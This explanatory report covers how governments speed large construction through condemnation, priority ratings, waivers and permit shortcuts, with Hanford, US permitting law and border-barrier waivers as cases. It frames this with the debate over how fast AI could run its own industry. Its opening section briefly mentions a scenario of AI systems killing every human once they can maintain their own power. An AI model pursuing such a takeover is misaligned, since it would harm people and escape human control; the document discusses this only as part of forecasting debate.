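# Government permits and help in record-speed construction, from the Manhattan Project to AI data centers

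## How permits lengthen a build and how governments shorten them

Large industrial projects take years, partly because of the work itself and partly because the builder needs permission to do it. A factory, power plant or data center needs land, environmental permits, electricity and often an operating license, and public bodies control most of these. A government that wants a project badly enough can take the land, waive a requirement, speed up a decision or overlook a violation. Facilitation is the general name for anything a government does to shorten a build.

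How much governments speed up construction matters to an argument about the risks of AI. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagreed over when AI systems could run their own mines, chip plants and power stations with no human labor. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist, gave it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty. He cited Waymo, whose driverless taxis work but will need years to spread because factories and regulatory approvals take time. Cotra wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI systems would destroy themselves if they killed every human before they could maintain their own power supply. If physical industry can only grow slowly, people have longer to notice trouble and respond.

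People who expect a fast expansion answer skeptics with examples of record-speed construction. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary by a contributor to a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, lists "factory build times, regulations" among the skeptics' bottlenecks. In response, it cites Willow Run, a Second World War factory that was producing a bomber every hour three years after the US government asked Ford to build it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, cited the same wartime conversions in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez when he imagined car plants converted to make robots. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) treats Tesla's Shanghai factory, built in 168 days, as current best practice, compared with one to two years for most factories. In Binder's model of a fully automated economy, output doubles in under 11 months if structures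 appear instantly, and in about 17 months if the capital put into them sits idle for two years.

Astral Codex Ten credits Willow Run's speed to nearly unlimited money and government support, along with talented managers and Ford's existing capacity. Binder's figure of 168 days covers only construction, not whatever officials settled before the work began. Such records reflect both engineering and permission, so a builder without the same permission should not expect the same speed. There is little other evidence. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody has worked out how long capable AI systems would need to build any particular technology.

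### What a builder needs, and who can refuse it

The names and details vary by country. In the United States a large plant may need most of the following.

| Requirement | What it settles | Who can refuse or stall it |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Who controls the site | Owners who will not sell |
| Zoning | Whether local law allows industry there | City or county councils; in some places, voters |
| Environmental review | What harm the project may do | The federal agency involved; groups that sue over a weak review |
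| Air permit | How much the plant may pollute, and with what controls | State or local air regulators; the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA); neighbors, in court |
| Water certification | Whether discharges meet water-quality rules | The state or tribe where the discharge begins |
| Grid connection | How much power the site gets, and when | The utility and the regional grid operator |
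| Building permit | Whether the design meets safety codes | The local building department |
| Operating license | Whether the finished plant may run | A specialist regulator, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a reactor |

Not every project needs a federal environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires these reviews, applies only to "major federal actions". According to a 2025 plan for AI infrastructure from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, this includes data centers that involve federal land or receive federal money. A company building on private land with its own funds can often avoid the review, though needing a federal permit may trigger it.

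Air permits are harder to avoid. Under the New Source Review program, a major source of pollution needs its permit before construction starts. The law firm Jenner & Block writes in *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026) that the process takes a year or more in many cases, because the applicant must model how pollution will spread, analyze control equipment, meet with the agency and wait while the public comments.

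States and tribes can block a federal permit by denying water certification. Headwaters Wire's *EPA finalizes rule limiting state Clean Water Act 401 reviews* (2026) explains that a federal agency may not license a project that could discharge into federally protected waters until the state or tribe certifies the discharge or waives certification. Congress allowed one year for this, but states could ask applicants to withdraw and resubmit their requests, which could restart the one-year period. On December 2, the EPA (2026) announced a final rule that limits these reviews to water quality and forbids states from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit.

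The longest wait is often for electricity. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that new American power plants of more than 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months in 2024 for approval of their grid requests, and then another 35 months before commercial operation. The paper estimates that a large data center takes about 24 months to go from project approval to running chips in the United States and 42 in Germany, excluding early land permitting and planning. It estimates 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, where officials can direct state-owned utilities to put AI projects first.

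In the same authors' model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled. That gives developers good reason to pay for their own gas turbines, lobby for a faster permit, or start work before the law clearly allows it.

### When a waiver saves time

Adding up the length of every permit overstates the delay they cause, because many run at the same time. The delay depends on the project's critical path. *Ten Best Practices*, from the scheduling guide of the US Government Accountability Office, defines this as the path of longest duration through a project's sequence of activities. It determines the earliest possible finishing date. Other tasks have float, meaning they can slip by some amount without delaying the finish, so speeding them up does not make the project finish sooner.

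A hypothetical plant needs 12 months of approvals and 18 months of construction. If the builder must hold every approval before breaking ground, the plant opens in month 30. If a waiver (a decision that a legal requirement does not apply to a project) removed all the approvals, the plant would open 12 months earlier, in month 18.

If officials instead let construction begin after four months while they finish the remaining paperwork, the plant opens in month 22. The last approval still arrives in month 12, but the builder needs it only to switch the plant on, so it could arrive ten months later without delaying the opening. Waiving all the permits would now save four months.

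If the project also needs a transformer that is ordered on the first day and takes 24 months to arrive, the building is ready in month 22 but can't open until month 24, assuming for simplicity that installation takes no time. With a waiver, the building is ready in month 18, but the transformer still arrives in month 24, so the project finishes no sooner.

A plant opens when it has been built, approved and equipped, which happens in month max(*s* + *B*, *A*, *E*). Here *s* is the number of months before construction may start, *B* is the number of months construction takes, *A* is the month of the last approval and *E* is the month the equipment arrives. A full waiver sets *s* and *A* to zero, so the plant opens in month max(*B*, *E*).

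| Schedule | Opens without waiver | Opens with waiver | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals, then building | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Building starts after month 4 | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Building starts after month 4; equipment ordered on day one | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Approvals, then building; equipment ordered on day one | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| Approvals, then building; equipment ordered only once approved | 36 | 24 | 12 |

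The bottom two rows differ only in whether the builder will order a transformer before the permits arrive. A cautious company will not buy one for a plant that may never get permission, which puts the approvals back on the critical path. If the government could convince that company on the first day that approval was coming, the company would order at once and open in month 30 instead of 36, even though the permits would arrive no sooner.

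Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that large transformers take more than two years to obtain on average in North America, and up to five, while large gas turbines take two to three years or more. A faster air permit may not shorten the build of a data center that needs either.

### Five kinds of help, and how each can come undone

Compulsory powers are the most forceful kind of government help, and the only kind that acts directly on an equipment queue. A government can condemn private land, which means buying it whether or not the owner agrees, and can use priority ratings to decide whose orders a supplier fills first. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, relied on both powers. IFP wanted the president to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to put data-center orders for turbines, transformers and switchgear first. In the short run, this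 would not increase the supply of turbines, so other customers would wait longer. A later president can withdraw a rating, and Congress can repeal the power behind it. Landowners can go to court over the price or over whether the taking serves a public use, but IFP notes that judges have generally deferred to the Energy Department when it condemns land under the Atomic Energy Act.

A waiver removes the requirement, as when a state gives up its right to certify a project's discharges. Under NEPA, an agency can similarly use a categorical exclusion to exempt a whole class of projects from detailed review. A later administration can stop granting waivers, and courts can strike down a waiver that the agency had no power to grant. The builder then lacks an approval it never applied for, and in the hypothetical plant above, the 12 months of paperwork would start after the walls were up. Reversals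 take time, however. IFP points out that the first Trump administration lost many lawsuits because it rushed to rescind rules.

Expedited approval keeps the permit requirement but shortens the decision or divides it into stages. Shanghai officials took this approach with Tesla's permits. In a sense, the US Defense Department did too in 1990, during the Gulf War, when it used emergency arrangements in place of the usual environmental review. Because the builder gets a permit, this approach is more legally secure than a waiver. Opponents have to persuade a court that the agency skipped something the law required, and a judge who agrees can cancel the permit or send it back to the agency to redo.

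An early-start permit lets a builder begin before the final decision, at its own risk. Tesla built much of its factory near Berlin on such permits. American air rules are stricter. According to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026), they bar a company from laying foundations or underground pipes for a polluting unit until it has its permit. In May, the EPA (2026) proposed redefining when construction begins. According to SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026), the change would let companies build more before getting a permit, provided that the parts emit nothing. Comments closed on June 29, and the EPA had not issued a final rule by early December.

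If a builder starts early, the regulator can still refuse the final permit and leave the builder with the loss, but environmental groups doubt that regulators would. NRDC Action Fund's *Help Stop Data Centers from Polluting Your Air*, a campaign letter against the EPA proposal, argues that once a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a half-finished plant, the pressure to approve it becomes overwhelming. This is a campaigner's argument, but it is plausible, and it applies to officials who want the jobs as much as to those who fear a lawsuit. Neighbors can end up bearing a risk that formally belongs to the builder, because they get their say only after construction is under way.

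Under non-enforcement, a regulator sees work that may lack a required permit and lets it continue without issuing a written decision. The AI company xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data center for months before it held an air permit, and local regulators did not stop it. Non-enforcement can save as much time as a waiver, but it protects the builder far less because the legal duty remains in force. The regulator can later decide to act, a higher agency can step in, or a new government can bring a case over past violations. The Clean Air Act also lets residents and environmental groups bring citizen suits against polluters. A court that finds a violation can order the equipment shut off and impose penalties for the time it ran.

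## Wartime powers and the Manhattan Project, 1942–1945

The Hanford Engineer Works, on the Columbia River in Washington State, made plutonium for the Manhattan Project. Its nuclear reactors, which engineers called piles, turned a little of their uranium fuel into plutonium, and nearby chemical plants separated out the plutonium. In mid-December 1942 the Army had not yet chosen a site. The first reactor started up in September 1944, 21 months later.

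To build Hanford, the government used condemnation to get land where people were living and priority ratings to get materials that other war programs had already ordered. The builders needed no environmental review, air permit or reactor license, because Congress created those requirements only after the war.

### Ten weeks from search to possession

Army Colonel Franklin Matthias and two engineers from DuPont, the chemical company that would design and build the plant, left on December 16 to look for a site. According to *Hanford*, a chapter in a history of the project, they viewed six places in three states and preferred Hanford for its isolation, long building season and hydroelectric power.

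The Army wanted a large site because scientists in Chicago thought that in some weather a sudden release of radioactivity could be dangerous as far as 40 miles away, according to the Department of Energy. It also wanted the site to be sparsely populated and "as inexpensive and little suited for other purposes as possible," according to a later history of the purchase by the Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project. The area it chose covered about 670 square miles and had some 1,500 residents. Nearly nine-tenths of the land was poor grazing land, and the federal government already owned a sixth of the area. The Army therefore had fewer people to pay, move or face in court.

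Most of the land dates below come from the Manhattan District, and most of the construction dates come from *Hanford Takes Shape*, another chapter of the same project history.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 16, 1942 | The search party leaves |
| January 2, 1943 | It completes a preliminary site report |
| February 8 | The Secretary of War orders the purchase |
| February 23 | A federal judge grants possession of the first 193,833 acres |
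| March 6 | Residents receive notices to leave |
| March | Construction begins |
| July 5 | The Army expels the remaining owners from the land it is buying |
| August 27 | Crews break ground on the first reactor's water plant |
| October 7 | The first trial over compensation opens |
| February 1944 | Work starts on the reactor itself |
| September 1944 | The reactor starts up |
| December 31, 1946 | 237 compensation cases are still open |

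Only 15 days passed between the Secretary's directive and the judge's order. The Army's earlier experience helped it move quickly. The project's director, General Leslie Groves, had managed the Army's domestic construction program, which the Nuclear Museum puts at a million men and $8 billion, four times the cost of the Manhattan Project. The Army engineers who bought the land at Hanford already had appraisers, forms and a manual.

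### How the Army could move in before settling the price

The Second War Powers Act of March 1942 let the Secretary of War buy or condemn any real estate he considered necessary for the war. For fast construction, its most useful provision let the government occupy land and build on it as soon as it filed a condemnation petition, "notwithstanding any other law." The owner kept the right to fair compensation and could ask a jury to set it, but could not keep the Army off the land in the meantime.

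At Hanford, the government's lawyers filed one petition that described the outer boundary of the central area, and Judge Lewis Schwellenbach granted possession the same day. Appraisers then valued each tract, and negotiators made offers. An owner who accepted signed an option to sell at that price, and the Army dropped the tract from the court case once it had paid. If an owner refused, the government filed a declaration of taking, which transferred the title and required the government to deposit its estimate of the tract's value with the court. A jury could later award the owner more.

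The Office of the Chief of Engineers' *Basic Data on Hanford Engineer Works* (1943) says the Army chose this method to get the whole area at once. Most owners had not yet received an offer, so the petition did not mean they had rejected one. The Army signed its first option on March 10 and paid that owner on April 30, more than two months after it had gained the right to enter.

Buying the land first would have taken far longer. The Army wanted to own 2,008 tracts outright. At its best pace, between March and October 1943, it settled about 108 a month. At that rate, buying them all would have taken about 19 months, until around October 1944, after the first reactor had started.

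That comparison exaggerates what the wartime law added. The Army could have bought the construction areas first and left the rest for later. A 1931 law also let the government take title, even in peacetime, by filing a declaration of taking. The Army filed its first declaration at Hanford on May 20, 12 weeks after the judge's order. The Second War Powers Act may therefore have saved closer to three months than 19. Three months is a rough guess, because the Army already had possession and was in no rush to file declarations.

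The Army took less land than it could have. It leased a ring of land around the center, and farther out it paid owners a standard $1 per tract to accept restrictions, including a ban on any use that might increase the area's population. Because food was scarce, it let many farmers on the land it was buying stay to harvest their crops. Construction did not yet need those fields, so this did not delay the reactors.

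The land became more expensive in 1943, when the harvest was exceptionally good and crop prices were rising. The Army had valued each tract as of February 23, when the crops were dormant and added nothing to the price. The Justice Department decided that owners who had not yet signed should get the value of their land on the day the government took it, including any growing crops. Appraisers had to revise their figures, and owners had good reason to wait. People were also stealing fruit, and the Army worried that outsiders moving around the site were a security risk. On July 5 it ordered every remaining owner off the land it was buying, with two days' notice, and then brought in federal prisoners to pick the fruit.

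### Why Matthias settled out of court

Groves counted about 2,000 tracts in the purchase in *Hanford Engineer Works, Washington*, a memorandum he sent to the general in charge of Army supply on March 23, 1944. The Army had bought and paid for 683 directly, and about 1,200 more were in condemnation. The government had paid in part for 226 of these and in full for 110. The former owners of at least 860 tracts had received nothing thirteen months after the judge let the Army onto the land.

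Matthias, who ran the site, preferred to settle claims out of court. *Hanford Takes Shape* explains that he did so to save time, which mattered more to the project than money. Landowners' lawsuits could not stop construction, since the Army already had possession of the land, but trials took up officials' time and kept angry people talking about a secret plant. Jurors also had to walk around the site to see the land they were valuing. Groves asked the Justice Department to end those visits if it could. He also wanted more government lawyers and judges, and wrote that the cases had to close if the project was to stay as secret as the president had ordered.

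For months Matthias could settle with few landowners, because negotiators could not offer enough. The first jury awards, in October 1943, were well above the Army's appraisals. Settlements fell from about 108 a month to fewer than seven as owners realized they might do better in court. In April 1944 the War and Justice departments agreed to pay up to 20 percent more than the highest government appraisal for farmland, and up to $1.50 an acre for grazing land. Settlements recovered to about 75 a month.

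By the end of 1946, the Manhattan District expected the Hanford land to cost about $5.1 million, not counting rent and administration. Despite the jury awards the District complained about, this was close to the Office of the Chief of Engineers' original estimate of about $5.2 million, which included a year's rent. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Groves and his staff spent about $2.2 billion in all by the end of the war. The land came to less than a quarter of one percent of that, so the Army could have offered its owners considerably more, and sooner, without straining the budget.

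### What a priority rating could do

In 1942 American factories had more war orders than they could fill. The War Production Board, the agency that controlled industrial output, ranked these orders with priority ratings, and manufacturers could not refuse a rated order. The Manhattan District's history of the priorities program (1947) gives the project's ratings as follows.

| Date | Rating |
|---|---|
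| July 1942 | AA-3 for the whole project |
| September 26, 1942 | Power to give individual orders AAA, the highest rating |
| March 22, 1943 | AA-2X for the whole project |
| July 1, 1944 | AA-1 for the whole project |

President Roosevelt had put the bomb ahead of every other war program, yet its first priority rating was the same as ordinary war construction's. This was partly because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had reserved the higher ratings for programs such as landing craft, aircraft and synthetic rubber, and partly because an ordinary rating drew less attention.

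The AA-3 priority rating was too low for much of what the builders needed. Early in 1943 the project was negotiating with General Electric for $5 million of urgent equipment, and found that about 80 percent of the company's orders already carried the higher AA-1 rating. The project's order would have waited behind most of the company's other orders, so officials raised it to AAA, which moved it ahead of them.

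Groves had asked for that power in 1942. The War Production Board normally wanted a detailed reason for each AAA rating, but the project could not give one without revealing secrets. The board therefore let the project's own liaison officer in Washington issue the ratings and report each one within 24 hours. No other program had such an arrangement. Between October 1944 and February 1945, the project received about $9 million of the roughly $22 million in AAA ratings issued nationally, more than either the Navy or the rest of the Army.

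The two increases in the general rating did little to move the project ahead of others, because each came when the board was also raising the ratings of other construction projects. The District describes its program as keeping up with a "gradual inflation of priorities."

When even an AAA rating was not enough, the board could issue a directive, a written instruction to a particular factory about what to make next or whose order to delay. The District obtained more than a thousand directives through one division of the board and about 1,200 more for steel. In one of them, in September 1944, the board ordered the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that supplied Hanford's electricity, to serve the site before any other customer in an emergency, "regardless of contractual obligations," but no such emergency occurred.

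This help delayed other war programs. The District admits that its last-minute orders upset factory schedules and held up important work elsewhere. It once took a piece of manufacturing equipment bound for the Soviet Union. The Soviets eventually agreed to this and got a replacement.

### Shortages that a rating could not end

Priority ratings worked badly when too many orders had the top one. At Thordarson Electric in Chicago, which made transformers and filters, more than 100 of the project's orders were rated AAA. Each contractor told the company that its job was the most important in the war. The factory could not tell which orders to fill first, and the project's Washington office had to sort out the schedule.

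A priority rating also could not help when nobody had time to build a machine. In early 1944 the project's laboratory at Los Alamos needed 70 machine tools, and manufacturers quoted four to six months. A directive would have taken tools from other important programs. Officials instead got all 70 from an aircraft factory on Long Island after hearing that it was losing its contracts. They posted an officer inside so that nobody else could remove the tools and kept Army trucks ready outside.

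Hanford's worst shortage was of workers. The government could direct a factory's production and sometimes move its workers. For example, a directive moved about 300 machinists within the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers to make pumps for another Manhattan Project plant. But Congress never authorized drafting civilians into war jobs, so thousands of workers who disliked Hanford left.

The Manhattan District's construction history (1946) reports that recruiters interviewed 262,040 people and hired 94,307 to build the plant. The construction camp held about 50,000 people at its peak. Recruiters looked as far as Alaska and Canada, paid travel costs, and favored men with draft deferments or exemptions. Many recruits found a half-built camp with little to do after work and soon quit, and the turnover threatened to delay the job. Conditions improved in the second half of 1943, when managers raised pay,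 added recreation halls, and improved services.

In January 1944, Nichols (1944), the colonel in charge of the Manhattan District, told Groves that Hanford had missed its early labor targets and needed a larger workforce to catch up. The site had 31,500 workers and would need 38,000 to 48,000 to finish its three reactors, depending on how far apart they were scheduled. He recommended the fastest schedule, which left two months between reactors and needed the most workers.

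### Secrecy and money

Few people outside the project knew enough to object to it. *Legend and Legacy*, a history of the site, records that state and local officials did not know what the huge buildings in the desert were for. Vice President Harry Truman learned of the bomb only after Roosevelt died. According to *The Manhattan Project*, secrecy let the project's leaders make decisions without much regard for ordinary politics. Groves could count on money as long as the White House supported him, and members of Congress who might have opposed spending on an unproven process did not know about it.

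Secrecy also caused trouble for the people doing the work. Nobody would tell Hanford's landowners why the Army wanted their farms, but they could see DuPont's name on workers' badges, and a rumor spread that the government was seizing their land for the company. The Manhattan District believed the rumor turned local jurors against it and raised the awards to landowners. It later conceded that a short announcement calling Hanford a government war plant with DuPont as the contractor might have prevented much of this.

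Secrecy also made it harder to give the project special treatment. Several times in the winter of 1944–45, the government suspended nonessential rail traffic in the eastern half of the country. The government could not exempt the project by name without drawing attention, so staff had to identify the railcars involved and get each one released. They avoided delays to the project, but the work took people and planning that an openly favored project would not have needed.

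### How much of the speed came from legal power

The law mattered most at the beginning, because DuPont could not build a camp, lay roads or start on a reactor until it had permission to enter the land. A three-month delay in early 1943 would probably have pushed back everything that followed.

Once the Army had the land in February 1943, more power over landowners would not have shortened any of the remaining steps. Crews did not break ground on the first reactor's water plant until late August, and they began the reactor itself in February 1944. The base and shield took until mid-May. Workers needed another month to stack the graphite and fit the top shield, and two more for wiring and pipes.

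In the summer of 1943, DuPont stopped work on Hanford's chemical separation plants because it lacked workers and finished drawings, and moved its people to the first reactor. Although the Army had long since obtained the land, *Hanford Takes Shape* says that the plants were only two huge holes in the ground at the end of the year.

Government money also sped up the project by letting it take risks that an ordinary company would refuse, because taxpayers would bear the loss if a process failed. Groves and DuPont fixed designs before the research was finished, knowing they would have to change some of them. *The Manhattan Project* says that the program skipped pilot plants altogether. That is slightly too strong for plutonium, since a small pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, began running in November 1943, but by then Hanford had been under construction for eight months.

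DuPont's contribution is hard to separate from the government's, because the company was there at the government's request. The Army had first given the whole project to another engineering firm, Stone and Webster. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official 1945 account of the project, by October 1942 the work looked too scattered and too complicated for one company to do at the speed required. DuPont was very reluctant to take over the plutonium plant. *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* reports that the company began work under an informal letter, and that the parties wrote down the full scope only about nine months later. An AAA rating could move an order forward, but someone still had to know what to order. DuPont brought the habits of a large industrial builder, ordering steel and other slow items as soon as a design was firm enough, storing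 them until needed, and dividing similar orders among several suppliers. Its purchasing staff placed some 47,000 orders.

Nobody can say exactly how much time each of these saved during the 21 months. The wartime power of entry probably saved a few months compared with the peacetime procedure, and much more compared with buying the land by agreement. The ratings saved months on particular pieces of equipment, though a delay in one item would not always have delayed the plant. Neither would have produced a reactor in 1944 without DuPont's designers, a nearly unlimited budget and a construction workforce the size of a city.

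The project followed a similar course at Oak Ridge, where it enriched uranium for the other type of bomb, which suggests that Hanford was typical. The Manhattan District acquired more than 58,000 acres there, also by condemnation, and gave some families only weeks to leave. Materials also remained scarce after the land was secure. One plant needed so much copper for its electromagnets that buying it would have disrupted the production of artillery shells, so the project borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury instead.

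### Who bore the cost

The Army estimated that it had displaced about 1,500 people. Schroeder, in *Displacement at Hanford*, puts the number at about 2,000. Part of the difference may come from the towns of Hanford and White Bluffs, which had a combined population of 964 in 1940 according to Schroeder, while the Army counted 300 residents there in 1943.

Most of the notices that arrived on March 6 gave people 30 days to leave, but some farmers near the edge of the site could stay until after the harvest. The different dates confused neighbors and led to different valuations of similar land. Families then had to buy new farms while land prices were high, often before the government had paid them. Even those who won in court could not always replace what they had lost. Workers demolished most of Hanford and White Bluffs and reburied the bodies from the White Bluffs cemetery in another town.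 "We loved that Columbia River and the bluffs by it," a former resident recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Evicted from the Land*.

Whether the Army's offers were fair is still disputed. The Manhattan District called the charges against its appraisers unjust. It hired two local real-estate men to check 140 tracts, and their total came within 3 percent of the District's. But the Army was paying them, and they differed from its appraisers on individual properties. Juries often doubled the Army's figure, and Schroeder cites increases of as much as 600 percent. The jurors may have been biased, as the Army believed, but Norman Littell, the Justice Department official in charge of the government's side of these cases, told the court in October 1944 that the appraisals contained basic errors. The simplest explanation for part of the gap is the date of valuation, since an orchard in February, with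 no value given to its crop, was worth much less than the same orchard in July.

Native Americans lost land and river that they had used for far longer than the farmers, and most had no title for the Army to buy. The National Park Service's *About Hanford* lists the Yakama, Umatilla, Nez Perce and Wanapum among the peoples the Army barred from the site. The Wanapum received special permission to fish near White Bluffs in 1943, but the military withdrew it two years later. The trials in which juries could award farmers more money did not help people who had lost access to a fishing place.

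Hanford's longest-lasting effect is its radioactive waste. Its underground tanks came to hold more than 50 million gallons, most of which dates from the Cold War, when the government kept the plant running and added more reactors. But most of the radioactive iodine that Hanford released into the air escaped between 1944 and 1947, before the operators had installed effective filters. People living downwind did not know about the releases and had no chance to object.

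Decades later, many people who had lived downwind of Hanford sued. Archives West's *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection, 1942-1997*, a guide to the papers of the lawyer Roy Haber, lists his firm as one of 19 that represented them. Haber worked on the cases for 21 years, and many ended in settlements. The plaintiffs had to show how much radiation had reached them in the 1940s, and experts disagreed about whether anyone could still reconstruct the doses reliably.

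## Laws that limited building by order, and the exceptions they kept, 1946–2018

In 1943 nobody outside the government could make the Army explain why it wanted Hanford, study the harm the plant might do, or wait for a permit. Between 1946 and 1977 Congress gave outsiders ways to demand all three. It also left exceptions, some for private builders and some for presidents in an emergency. In the widest exception, passed in 2005, Congress let the secretary of homeland security waive almost any law that slowed construction of barriers on the Mexican border. The barrier project shows how much time a government can save by removing permits, and what still delays construction without them.

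### Reasons, studies and permits

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 set general rules for how federal agencies make decisions. To make a rule, an agency must publish its proposal, take public comments and explain the final version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Barriers Along the U.S. Borders*, a legal guide for members of Congress, it must also publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. People harmed by a federal decision, including a permit, can ask a court to cancel it because it is arbitrary or because the agency skipped a required step. Builders can also ask a court to order an agency to act if it has unreasonably delayed a decision.

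NEPA, which took effect on January 1, 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before carrying out, funding or approving them. Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026) describes three levels of study. A routine action can qualify for a categorical exclusion, which takes days or weeks. If the agency expects no significant effect, or doesn't know, it writes an environmental assessment. If it foresees a significant effect, it must write an environmental impact statement, which takes the longest. For an impact statement, the agency announces that it is starting, publishes a draft, takes comments, publishes a final version and records its decision.

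Neighbors, states and environmental groups thus gained a chance to comment and, through the 1946 act, to sue over a study that left something out. A judge who agrees with them can stop the work until the agency fixes the study. Opponents can use NEPA to delay a project this way, but they cannot veto it, because the agency may still approve a harmful project once the study is complete.

The 1970 Clean Air Act applied directly to private companies. It made states review large new sources of pollution before construction, and amendments in 1977 turned that review into today's New Source Review permits. In areas with clean air, a plant usually needs one of these permits if it could emit more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant. The company must install the best available controls and show that the air will stay within national limits. In an area that already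 exceeds a limit, the threshold can be lower, and the company must also get other polluters to cut their emissions by at least as much as its plant will add. A plant below the threshold needs only a simpler state permit, so builders have a reason to keep their emissions estimates under it.

State and local regulators issue most of these permits, so they gained the most power to delay a private plant. Neighbors can comment on a draft permit and appeal the final one. Congress added the citizen suit for cases when regulators fail to act. A resident who believes a company is breaking the law usually gives the company, the state and the EPA 60 days' notice. If neither government sues in that time, the resident can. Any penalties go mostly to the Treasury. The NAACP later brought such a suit over xAI's turbines.

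### How long federal reviews take

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 impact statements. The council, a White House office, measured the time from the notice that a review was starting to the final statement.

| Statements finished in | Median time, in months | Finished within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | about 42 | 21% |
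| 2017–2020 | about 37 | 27% |
| 2021–2024 | about 29 | 39% |
| 2024 alone | about 26 | 41% |

An older official figure of 4.5 years is the mean for 2010–2018, counted to the agency's decision, and the median was 3.5 years. A few very slow reviews pull up the mean. Fifteen statements took between 13 and 14 years, while 118 took a year or less.

These figures provide little information about factories, because the council did not separate construction projects from land-management plans and new regulations, or subtract months when an agency or applicant had stopped work. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group critical of efforts to cut back these reviews, argues that the reviews are rarely the main cause of a project's delay. The council's data can't confirm or refute this, because they show how long reviews took but not whether anyone was ready to build.

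About 99 percent of NEPA reviews end with a categorical exclusion or an environmental assessment rather than an impact statement, the longest form of review. The Transportation Department's assessments took an average of 9.6 months in 2021–2023. Since 2023 the law has set deadlines of one year for an assessment and two for an impact statement, or three if the action is extraordinarily complex, according to the Clean Air Task Force.

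Many private factories need no federal environmental review. An air permit from the EPA does not trigger one, because Congress exempted decisions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA in 1974. A large gas-fired plant can therefore need a demanding air permit but no impact statement. It may still need a review under state law, as in California, or a federal permit to fill wetlands, which does trigger NEPA review.

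### Powers that Congress left to presidents

The Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law, kept the wartime priority ratings in a simpler form. There are now two ratings, DO and DX, and DX orders go ahead of DO orders. The president can use them for national defense, which Congress has defined broadly enough to include energy production. The act protects suppliers from damages when a rated order makes them late for another customer. It also allows loans and purchases to help companies expand, which can eventually shorten waits for all customers.

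The original Defense Production Act also let the president requisition equipment and condemn property, but Congress let those powers lapse in 1953. Most of the act's other powers expire unless Congress renews them, as it did in 2018 for seven years. A priority rating under the act does not remove any permit requirement, so a company could get its turbine years early and still have to wait for permission to install it.

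The Clean Air Act lets the president grant two narrow kinds of exemption. The first excuses a plant from a standard for hazardous air pollutants for up to two years at a time, if the technology to meet the standard is not available and national security requires the exemption. The second excuses polluting equipment owned by the executive branch from many requirements for up to a year at a time, if this is in the "paramount interest of the United States". Neither lets a private company build a major source of pollution without the permit the act requires.

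### A waiver for every law

In 1996 Congress told immigration authorities to add two more layers to a 14-mile fence near San Diego. It let them waive NEPA and the Endangered Species Act, though they apparently never did. More than eight years later the fence was still unfinished. California's Coastal Commission had essentially stopped it under a different federal law, which requires federal projects to fit a state's coastal program as far as practicable. Congress had not let the authorities waive that law in 1996.

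Partly because of this delay, the REAL ID Act of 2005 let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive "all legal requirements" whose removal the Secretary considered necessary for fast construction. A waiver takes effect on publication. Opponents have 60 days to sue over it, can argue only that it violates the Constitution, and can appeal only to the Supreme Court.

The new power could restart a stopped project quickly. On October 5, 2007, two environmental groups sued over fence and road building in the San Pedro conservation area in Arizona. Five days later a judge halted the work because the agencies had not done the assessment NEPA required. On October 26, 16 days after the halt, the Secretary published a waiver for the area, which allowed construction to resume.

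In August 2017 the Secretary of Homeland Security waived 37 federal laws for projects near San Diego, and in September 27 laws for three miles of fence near Calexico, California. *Southwest Border* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, lists laws the department waived between 2017 and 2021, including NEPA, the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act, the Safe Drinking Water Act and a law protecting Native American graves. Earlier waivers also covered state laws on the same subjects.

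Plaintiffs argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed its lawmaking power to an official, but a federal judge in San Diego rejected the argument in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *District Court Decision May Help Pave the Way* (2018) reports that the judge found Congress had set sufficient limits, because the waivers could apply only to border barriers and roads, and only when needed for speed. The judge also noted that the executive branch has its own constitutional authority over the border. The same agency's *Barriers Along the U.S. Border* (2023) reports that secretaries had used the power more than thirty times by October 2023, and that every constitutional challenge had failed.

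California and several environmental groups also argued that the law did not authorize the 2017 projects. The Ninth Circuit agreed to hear that claim but ruled for the government in *In re Border Infrastructure Environmental Litigation* (2019). Homeland Security admitted that it had not complied with NEPA, but the court held that the waiver defeated the NEPA claim. By then all but one part of the construction was finished or under way.

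The Congressional Research Service suggested that the San Diego ruling might encourage Congress to write similar waivers for other work. A waiver for private data centers would probably be harder to defend with the same reasoning, because the president has no comparable constitutional authority over private industry.

Homeland Security has since expanded its use of the power to waive laws for border barriers. In October 2025 it waived procurement laws for barrier contracts throughout the Rio Grande Valley sector, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In June 2026 the administration waived environmental rules to allow barriers inside Big Bend National Park, according to Reason's *Texas Landowners Face a Difficult Decision* (2026).

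### What slowed the barrier once the laws were gone

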